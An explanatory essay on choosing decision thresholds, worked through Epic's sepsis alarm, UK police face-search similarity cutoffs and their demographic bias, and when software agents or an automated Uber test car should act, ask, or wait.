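Developers usually set a language model's refusal threshold, but hospitals that buy a sepsis alarm set the alarm's threshold themselves. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are hard to tell from those of other illnesses. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches the hospital's cutoff.

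### The first version at Michigan

Epic built the first version from the records of three health organizations, which did not include Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model there in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that the model gave a random stay with sepsis a higher score than a random stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported an area of 0.76 to 0.83.

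Michigan used a cutoff of 6, which gave these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm detected 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and did not sound in 83% of the stays without sepsis (its specificity). It sounded in 18% of all stays, and about one alarm in eight was correct.

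A hospital operations committee had chosen the cutoff of 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The paper notes that 6 is within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, but mentions no estimate of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, as saying that the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. If so, a cutoff of 6 treats a miss as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. But the 2021 study found the model poorly calibrated, so a score of 6 may not have meant a 6% chance at Michigan.

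Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health authorities.

The cutoff time for counting scores can alone change the result by more than the gap between the two sets of figures. On 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, Kamran and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they stopped once a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they stopped at the first sign that clinicians were testing for sepsis or treating it. Antibiotic orders are among the model's inputs, so much of its apparent accuracy probably came from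 what doctors already suspected.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers 922,754 patients and reports a pooled result of 0.65. Results differed widely between sites, and cutoffs of 5, 6 and 8 were in use. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

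### When the alarm is worth having

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm. If treatment brings a benefit $B$ to a patient who has the disease and does harm $C$ to one who does not, the doctor should treat when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

Elkan's general formula gives this same treatment threshold. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer extended the threshold to cases where the doctor can first order an imperfect or risky test. The doctor then has two thresholds for the probability of disease, and should treat above the upper one, do nothing below the lower one, and test in between.

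A sepsis alert calls for a quick investigation, such as a bedside check and a blood test. A needless check does little harm, so the threshold for investigating should be low, but doctors may disagree about how low. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin (not the Elkan of the cost matrix) introduced decision curve analysis in 2006, which evaluates a model without settling that disagreement first. For every threshold $t$ that someone might hold, it calculates

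$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false alarms among $n$ patients. At a threshold of 10%, for example, each false alarm cancels one ninth of a true one.

Two policies need no model at all. A hospital can investigate nobody on the model's account and rely on its staff to notice sepsis as usual, which has a net benefit of zero. Or it can investigate everybody. An alarm is worth having only if it beats both. For Michigan's alarm and a threshold of 8%, the net benefit is

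$$\frac{843}{38{,}455} - \frac{6{,}128}{38{,}455}\times\frac{0.08}{0.92} = 0.0081.$$

That is as good as catching 8 cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold for investigating | Alarm at a cutoff of 6 | Investigate everybody | Investigate nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 8% | 8.1 | −14.8 | 0 |
| 20% | −17.9 | −167.0 | 0 |

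Following the alarm is better than investigating nobody when $t$ is below 843/6,971, or 12.1%, the share of alarms that were right. It is better than investigating everybody when $t$ is above 1,709/31,484, or 5.4%, the share of stays without an alarm in which the patient developed sepsis. So the alarm was useful only to a hospital that considered a miss between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital willing to investigate at a 3% risk would have done better to check every patient, and one that would act only at 20% to switch the alarm off.

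### What another cutoff could repair

Epic objected mainly to the cutoff used in the 2021 study. A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. The spokesperson called Michigan's cutoff of 6 relatively low and said it would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while physicians and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. This is reasonable, because a false alarm disrupts a busy ward nurse more than it disrupts a team whose job is to answer alarms. But 6 was within the range Epic suggested, and the area under the curve does not depend on the cutoff.

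A rough calculation shows how little another cutoff could have helped. Suppose the scores, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width, one for stays with sepsis and one for the rest, far enough apart to give an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At a specificity of 83%, these curves imply a sensitivity of 31%. This is close to the actual 33%, so the curves should be a fair guide to other cutoffs, though less so at the extremes.

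| Cutoff | Sepsis cases caught | Stays with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as measured | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Low enough to catch 80% of cases | 80% | 66% | 8% |
| High enough for one alarm in five to be right | 2% | 0.6% | 20% |

A new cutoff could still have prevented most of the harm from a bad one. For a hospital with a threshold of 20%, the cutoff of 6 loses the equivalent of 18 cases per 1,000 stays. Raising the cutoff far enough removes that loss, but only because the alarm then almost never sounds. The gain over having no alarm is less than 0.1 cases per 1,000. For a hospital with a threshold of 3%, lowering the cutoff raises the net benefit from 17.0 to about 37.8, but investigating everybody already achieves 37.5. Because the model discriminates so weakly, even a well-chosen cutoff is little better than whichever works best of having no alarm and investigating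 everybody, neither of which needs a model.

*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of moving the cutoff in 60,507 admissions to five hospitals in North Carolina. One hospital used a cutoff of 10, above Epic's suggested range.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% |
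| 8 | 85% | 73% |
| 10 | 78% | 81% |

Raising the cutoff from 5 to 10 would have prevented about 16,500 false alarms and missed about 280 more cases, so the higher cutoff was better unless a miss was more than about 58 times as bad as a false alarm. The results look much better than Michigan's mainly because they include scores from the whole stay. At a cutoff of 8, the alarm came before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures in only 20% of the admissions with confirmed sepsis (excluding COVID-19 cases). It came later in 65% and never in 15%. In many of the 280 extra missed cases, doctors would therefore already have suspected an infection.

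No cutoff can make the alarm useful if the model's scores add nothing to what the staff already know. When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before any sign of testing or treatment, 5% of the alarms at a cutoff of 6 were correct. Picking patients at random would have done about as well, because about 5% of all patients developed sepsis.

### Alarm fatigue

Net benefit gives the hundredth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first. But people who hear many false alarms start to respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Each further false alarm therefore takes up time checking a patient and also makes staff less likely to act on other alarms.

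Suppose an alarm sounds 100 times a week, 15 of them for real cases, and staff respond to 80% of the alarms, catching 12 cases. The hospital then lowers the cutoff, which adds 80 alarms, 5 of them real, and the response rate falls to 60%. Staff still catch 12 cases, but they now investigate 108 patients a week instead of 80. The lower cutoff therefore brings no benefit, even if a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm.

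Alarm fatigue also makes the best threshold depend on the patient population, which it would not if costs were fixed. If the cost of each alarm rises with the number of alarms, a hospital with sicker patients may need a higher threshold than one with healthier patients, even if both assign the same cost to a missed case.

Piatek reports that during the first wave of COVID-19, daily sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals in four health systems rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The cutoff stayed at 6. Michigan's nurses found the volume untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts. An interviewee in MedCity News (2021) describes "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each warning whether they were failing the patient.

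Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to fatigue and workload as much as to the model. Some of the ignored alerts may have been for patients staff were already treating, so the figure does not show how many useful warnings they missed.

### High risk and large benefit

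A sepsis alert can help a lower-risk patient more than a higher-risk one. It changes almost nothing for a patient with a 40% risk who is already on antibiotics, but it could matter a great deal for a patient with a 10% risk whom nobody has examined. Olaya and colleagues derive a decision rule for this kind of problem, using examples from marketing, where a discount is wasted on a customer who would have bought anyway. Their rule depends on how much the action changes the chance of a good outcome, as well as on the chance itself.

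At Michigan, the alarm caught sepsis in 843 patients, only 183 of whom had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60% received them in time and about 680 did not, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. If an alert is useful only for patients whose antibiotics would otherwise be late, 2.6% of the alarms were useful, and an alarm would have been useful in about 2.2% of the stays without one. Under that assumption, the range of thresholds at which the alarm beats both simple policies shrinks from 5.4–12.1% to 2.2–2.6%, so it would be the best choice for almost no hospital.

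That test is somewhat too strict, since a patient who gets antibiotics within three hours might have benefited from getting them sooner. But it assumes that an alert leads to faster treatment, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's model did not speed up antibiotics.

In its response to the Michigan study, Epic cited research on 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A later before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis once an alert based on the model was in use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this study relied on billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis may also diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among sepsis patients even if the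 alert prevented no deaths.

There is more evidence that alarms of other designs can help. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes an English system whose flagged patients had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Kshatri's *From AUC to Action* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it safely changes care, which the area under the curve cannot show.

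### A second version tuned to each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records, which changes the model as well as the cutoff. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all retrained it. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had an area of 0.65 to 0.84.

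To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found, for each one, the score at which the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last column of the table shows the range of thresholds over which an alarm set to that score has a higher net benefit, calculated as before, than investigating everybody or nobody.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% | Alarms that are right | Useful for thresholds of |
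|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 2–13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3–26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.5–25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 0.8–20% |

These ranges are mostly much wider than the first version's at Michigan, though the studies defined sepsis differently. The cutoffs still do not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, it would get many more alarms than it needs to catch 60%. The cutoffs differ because the same score means different things in the two tuned models. The base rate has little to do with it, since it was similar at the two sites (4.1% and 3.5% of the visits analyzed).

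Some patients meet the criteria for sepsis too early for any cutoff to help. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model had a usable score.

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Its area under the curve was 0.89 with the definition of sepsis used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 with two others. Unlike the first version at Michigan, it kept most of its accuracy when the team counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the alarms were right at any cutoff. In the team's decision curve analysis, the model was useful only at low thresholds,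 where false alarms matter little.

The team also chose cutoffs by the Youden index and got 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. This index in effect sets the threshold at the base rate, which was 2.9% in the first group and 10% in the second. A miss therefore counts as about 33 times as bad as a false alarm at the cutoff of 9, but 9 times as bad at the cutoff of 18, although the harm to a patient has not changed.

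In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local training at three Boston-area hospitals. They used a cutoff of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they used each patient's highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. But nurses and doctors see alerts one at a time. When the team checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that investigates every alert would gain from the alarm only if it thought a 4% risk of sepsis was enough to justify the work.

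Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which silences the alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

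## Similarity cutoffs in police face searches

A police face search compares a photo of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with everyone in a database, whereas a sepsis alarm scores one patient at a time. UK forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. A cutoff for facial similarity determines which people the search returns as possible suspects.

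### From a similarity score to a list of candidates

Face recognition software turns each photo into a set of numbers and scores how close two sets are. A search scores the suspect's photo against every photo in the database and sorts the results. The operator can limit the list by length, such as the top 200, or by a minimum score. A search limited only by length always returns candidates, even if the suspect is not in the database, while a search with a minimum score can return none.

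Each face search program scores the similarity of two photos on its own scale, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that they show the same person. The score depends only on the two photos, but the chance that a candidate is the suspect also depends on how likely the suspect is to be in the database and on how many other people in it look similar enough to pass the cutoff.

Suppose that photos of two different people score above the cutoff one time in a million.

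| Photos in the database | False candidates per search, on average | Searches with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 19 million | 19 | Nearly all |

Suppose also that there is an even chance that the suspect is in the database, and that a true match always passes. In the smallest database, about 98% of candidates are the right person. In the largest, an average search returns 19 false candidates and half a true one, so only one candidate in 39 is right, with the same cutoff and the same software. To keep false candidates to 1% of searches of 19 million photos, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in 1.9 billion. (The last column assumes that false matches are independent. In practice some people resemble many others, so false candidates are concentrated in fewer searches.)

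### Amazon's default of 80%

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, to compare all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It left the cutoff at the default similarity of 80% and got 28 matches, all of them wrong. People of color made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches.

Amazon replied that police should use a cutoff of 99%, and that 80% was meant for things like photos of everyday objects. In its own test with 850,000 faces, it found no false matches at 99%. Amazon counted only false matches in that test, so it did not measure how many correct matches police would lose. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known customer, said in 2019 that it did not use a cutoff at all. Amazon stopped offering the service to police in 2020.

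The ACLU's result works out to about two false matches per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 19 million photos would return about 40 false candidates.

### A higher cutoff that lasted a month

In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that their face search software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher cutoff. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

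*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) describes the council documents on which this account is based. The official publications confirm the differences between groups but do not mention the change or its reversal. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters what the cutoff is now. However, the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches when there is one to find. In the published tests, it found 99.0% of true matches at a cutoff of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police setting was probably no higher than about 0.80.

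Those tests appear in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photos, divided equally between Asian, Black and White women and men. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of searches that found the volunteer when the database contained another photo of them. The second is the percentage that returned someone else when the database contained no photo of the volunteer.

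| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 0.2 | 99.0 / 2.7 | 99.5 / 13.1 | 99.8 / 32.6 |
| Asian women | 96.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 3.0 | 100 / 20.9 | 100 / 48.0 |
| Asian men | 99.0 / 0.0 | 99.6 / 0.4 | 99.6 / 5.3 | 100 / 15.8 | 100 / 38.6 |
| Black women | 90.1 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 1.2 | 99.4 / 9.9 | 99.5 / 38.5 | 99.7 / 71.6 |
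| Black men | 83.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 0.4 | 99.5 / 6.2 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| White women | 92.1 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 0.1 | 98.9 / 3.2 | 99.5 / 14.9 |
| White men | 90.5 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 1.6 | 99.8 / 8.4 |

Without a cutoff, the software ranked the right photo first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It is harder to tell whether the top candidate is the suspect or just the most similar stranger.

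At a cutoff of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a wrong person about 100 times as often as searches for White women. At 0.70 the ratio fell to about five, but the gap between the two rates grew from 10 percentage points to 57. The lower cutoff looks fairer by the ratio, although it produces many more false candidates in every group. At 0.90 there were no false candidates, but a gap opened in how often the software found the right person, with a rate of 99% for Asian men and only 83% for Black men.

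The police database is about 105 times as large as the one in the test. If it had the same mix of people and photos, the 0.2% at a cutoff of 0.85 would become roughly one false candidate in every five searches, and the 2.7% at 0.80 would become about three per search. But the mix is different. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, 69% of people are White men and 1% are Black women. False candidates mostly come from the same group as the person in the searched photo, so a search for a White man has far more chances to return one in a database like that than in the test. The gap between groups in false candidates per search is therefore probably smaller in practice, even though the software is still much more likely to confuse two Black women than two White men.

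### What the forces lost

The fall from 56% to 14% may be a smaller loss of useful leads than it appears, because many possible matches are wrong. If police photos were as good as the test photos and the new cutoff was no higher than 0.90, the software would have found at least 92% of the true matches. In that case, since only 14% of searches returned anyone, at most about 15% can have had a true match to find. At least 41 of the 56 searches in every 100 that had previously returned candidates would then have returned only the wrong people.

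Crime scene photos, however, are often much worse than the test photos, which were sharp and mostly well posed. A blurred image of the right person may score far below 0.85, so the higher cutoff may also have removed many correct leads. The forces could have settled this by counting how many of the lost candidates had turned out to be the right person, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such count.

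A correct lead can help police find a suspect much sooner. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect typically took minutes with a face search and about 14 days without one. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used face recognition on camera footage, including footage from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. A search that misses such a man leaves him free for longer and may put other people in danger.

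### Human review and wrongful arrests

Police argue that a false candidate does little harm because people check every result. A trained operator compares the photos first, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. If those checks work, a wrong candidate takes a few minutes of staff time, and a low cutoff makes sense, just as a hospital might order a cheap blood test at a low risk of sepsis. As of November 2025, according to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

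The checks do not always work. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the January 2026 arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer, for a burglary more than 100 miles from his home. He spent 10 hours in a cell before officers showed him the suspect's picture, and they laughed at how little he resembled it. Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the software may have contributed, but said the arrest was not racial profiling because officers had compared the photos themselves. Choudhury was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021 and kept his photo after releasing him without charge.

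In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list of candidates from face-search software. The case shows the danger of a long list, since the software had rated 31 other people as closer matches to the suspect.

The laboratory tested only the software, so its figures don't measure how many false candidates reviewers reject. Reviewing is also harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has already picked the most similar faces out of millions, and a larger database will contain closer look-alikes.

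### Costs that fall on other people

Review lowers the right cutoff, but by how much depends on how often it fails. Let $B$ be the value of a correct lead, $c$ the cost of checking a wrong candidate and $H$ the harm of a wrongful arrest. If reviewers let a share $e$ of wrong candidates go on to arrest, police should consider a candidate when the probability of a correct match is above

$$\frac{c + eH}{B + c + eH}.$$

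Suppose a correct lead is worth 100 units, checking a candidate takes staff time worth 0.1, and a wrongful arrest does 50 units of harm. If one wrong candidate in 100 gets through review, a candidate is worth checking when the chance of a correct match is above 0.6%. If one in 10 gets through, the threshold rises to 4.9%. A police force that counted its own staff time but not the harm of wrongful arrests would set the threshold at 0.1%, which is too low in both cases. That threshold would be correct for what the force counts, so better statistics alone would not change its decision.

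Much of the harm from a lost lead also falls outside the force, on victims of crime. The two omissions could in principle cancel out, but investigators noticed the missing leads within a month and complained to the people who set the cutoff. People whom the software wrongly suggests usually do not know that it happened. Choudhury found out a week after his arrest, and only because he had filed a complaint.

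The public bodies that might have spoken for the people affected also lacked information. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. Police chiefs had known for more than a year. Damages make the police pay for some of the harm, but only when the person learns of the match and can prove what went wrong.

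### Separate cutoffs for different groups

The same similarity score can be stronger evidence for one group than for another. Suppose one suspect in ten is in the test database and each search returns at most one candidate. A candidate scoring above 0.80 would be the right person about 99% of the time in searches for White women, but only 53% of the time in searches for Black women. Police who use one cutoff for everyone would therefore accept much weaker evidence against Black women. Setting a separate cutoff for each group could make the standards of evidence more similar.

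The laboratory's figures allow a rough test of this idea. The table compares two single cutoffs with a mixed rule, giving each of the six groups equal weight in the averages.

| Cutoff | True matches found | Searches with a false candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 99.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.85 for everyone | 97.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.85 for Black women and all Asian people, 0.80 for the rest | 98.8% | 0.4% |

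Compared with a cutoff of 0.80 for everyone, the mixed rule removes almost nine tenths of the false candidates and loses only 0.3 true matches per 100. A rule based on ethnicity alone would do much worse for Black men. Raising their cutoff to 0.85 would lose 3.6 true matches per 100 searches and prevent only 0.4 false candidates, while the same cutoff for Black women loses 1.4 true matches and prevents 8.7 false candidates.

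These gains are probably too optimistic, because the mixed rule was fitted to the same results used to judge it. The 9.9% rate for Black women also has a standard error of 2.6 points. False candidates vary with age too, appearing in 5.2% of searches for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41, so six groups may not be enough.

Using the rule would be harder still. Someone would have to guess the suspect's ethnicity from a poor photo, or the software would have to choose each candidate's cutoff by the ethnicity in their custody record, which may be missing or wrong. Explicitly treating people differently by race would probably also face a legal challenge. Separate cutoffs could reduce the harm from this software, but software that confuses fewer people would help without these difficulties.

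### Inspection and replacement in 2026

The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these searches in 2026, and CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarizes the findings in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the 56% from before the brief change in 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of search, but nothing in them suggests that police have gone back to the higher cutoff.

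The inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Forces also did not always record their searches and had kept custody photos they should have deleted. Poor records make it harder to estimate how often review fails, the figure police most need to justify a low cutoff.

On November 4, 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor police and enforce standards. This body could take into account the costs that forces overlook, provided it can see the cutoffs they use and the outcomes of their searches.

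The Home Office has also chosen new software, made by Idemia, for a national face-matching service. The current program dates from 2020, and its maker has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office says police can use the replacement at settings with no significant variation between groups. That would not necessarily be an improvement, because the old software's differences in false matches were not statistically significant at 0.85 either. The new software's value depends on how many true matches it finds at such a setting, especially in poor photos. Police will have to choose a new cutoff because scores from different programs are not comparable.

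## Acting without asking: an automated car and software agents

A police face search produces a list of candidates, and people decide what to do with it. Automated cars and software agents (language models that operate tools such as web browsers) can act before anyone checks, though many can also ask first. Their designers therefore need two thresholds, one for interrupting a person with a question and a higher one for acting without asking.

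### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out both thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings. Each time the user opened a new email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and filled in an appointment if it was high.

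Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action. Say that a wanted action earns 1, an unwanted one costs $C$, asking costs 0.1 and doing nothing earns 0. If the user always gives the right answer, asking has an expected value of $p - 0.1$, so it beats doing nothing when $p$ is above 0.1. Acting has an expected value of $p - (1-p)C$, which is better than asking when

$$p > 1 - \frac{0.1}{C}.$$

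In a test environment, where an unwanted action might cost only 0.2, an agent should act when $p$ is above 0.5. In a live system, where the same action costs 20, it should act only when $p$ is above 0.995. In both settings, it should ask when $p$ is between 0.1 and the threshold for acting. If it couldn't ask, the thresholds for acting would fall to 0.17 and 0.95, because the only alternative would be to do nothing.

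Using the test threshold in the live system is much worse than using the live threshold in the test. For an agent that is 90% sure, asking has an expected gain of 0.8 points in either setting. Acting has an expected gain of 0.88 in the test but an expected loss of 1.1 in the live system. An agent that asks too readily loses at most 0.1 points per decision, the penalty for asking. An agent that acts at 50% confidence in the live system does 9.9 points worse on average than if it had asked.

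Horvitz points out that the thresholds also change with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Missing out on help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure, for example by showing the user the whole week if it could not work out the day of a meeting.

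### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

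| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down at the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", with no predicted path into the car's way |
| 1.5 | The label is "other" again, and the system plans to steer around her |
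| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system recognizes an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car was traveling at 43 mph when the system identified the emergency, and it hit the woman at 39 mph. The system had detected her in plenty of time but never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

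Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for very hard or very sudden braking. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

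The worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though not necessarily because the test car had braked needlessly.

### A delay that depended on the operator

Uber relied on the operator to brake during the delay. That makes the cost of a missed emergency depend on how often the operator steps in. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs 1, a collision costs 1,000 and the operator prevents a share $w$ of the collisions that the system would otherwise allow. The system should then brake when the probability of a real emergency is above

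$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000(1-w)}.$$

If the operator catches 999 emergencies in 1,000, the threshold is 50%, and waiting for better evidence makes sense. But the operator in Tempe was looking down at the console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records show that the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. If she missed every emergency while looking down and caught all the others, $w$ would be 66% and the threshold would fall to about 0.3%.

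The system also gave the operator no sound or light when the delay began. In Horvitz's terms, it left the decision to a person without asking. Even an alert at that point would probably have come too late. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken three seconds to respond to an alert that the system was about to hand back control. That situation was less urgent, but the response time suggests that a distracted person can do little in one second.

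The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking, and so could have acted without the alert, before the system recognized an emergency. The delay therefore mattered mainly if the operator was not watching the road, in which case it could be fatal.

Uber had good reason to expect that operators would sometimes stop watching. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as the systems become more reliable, because there is rarely anything to catch. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though supervisors seldom checked the in-car videos.

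In the fall of 2017, the company also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator's main job had been to take notes, but they could also spot hazards and discourage phone use. Without that person, relying on human braking was more dangerous, so automatic braking needed a lower threshold, even though the sensors and the road had not changed.

### What Uber changed

Removing the delay would not have been enough. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within that limit from the moment the system recognized the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, or to the low 20s with the looser limit that Uber adopted later.

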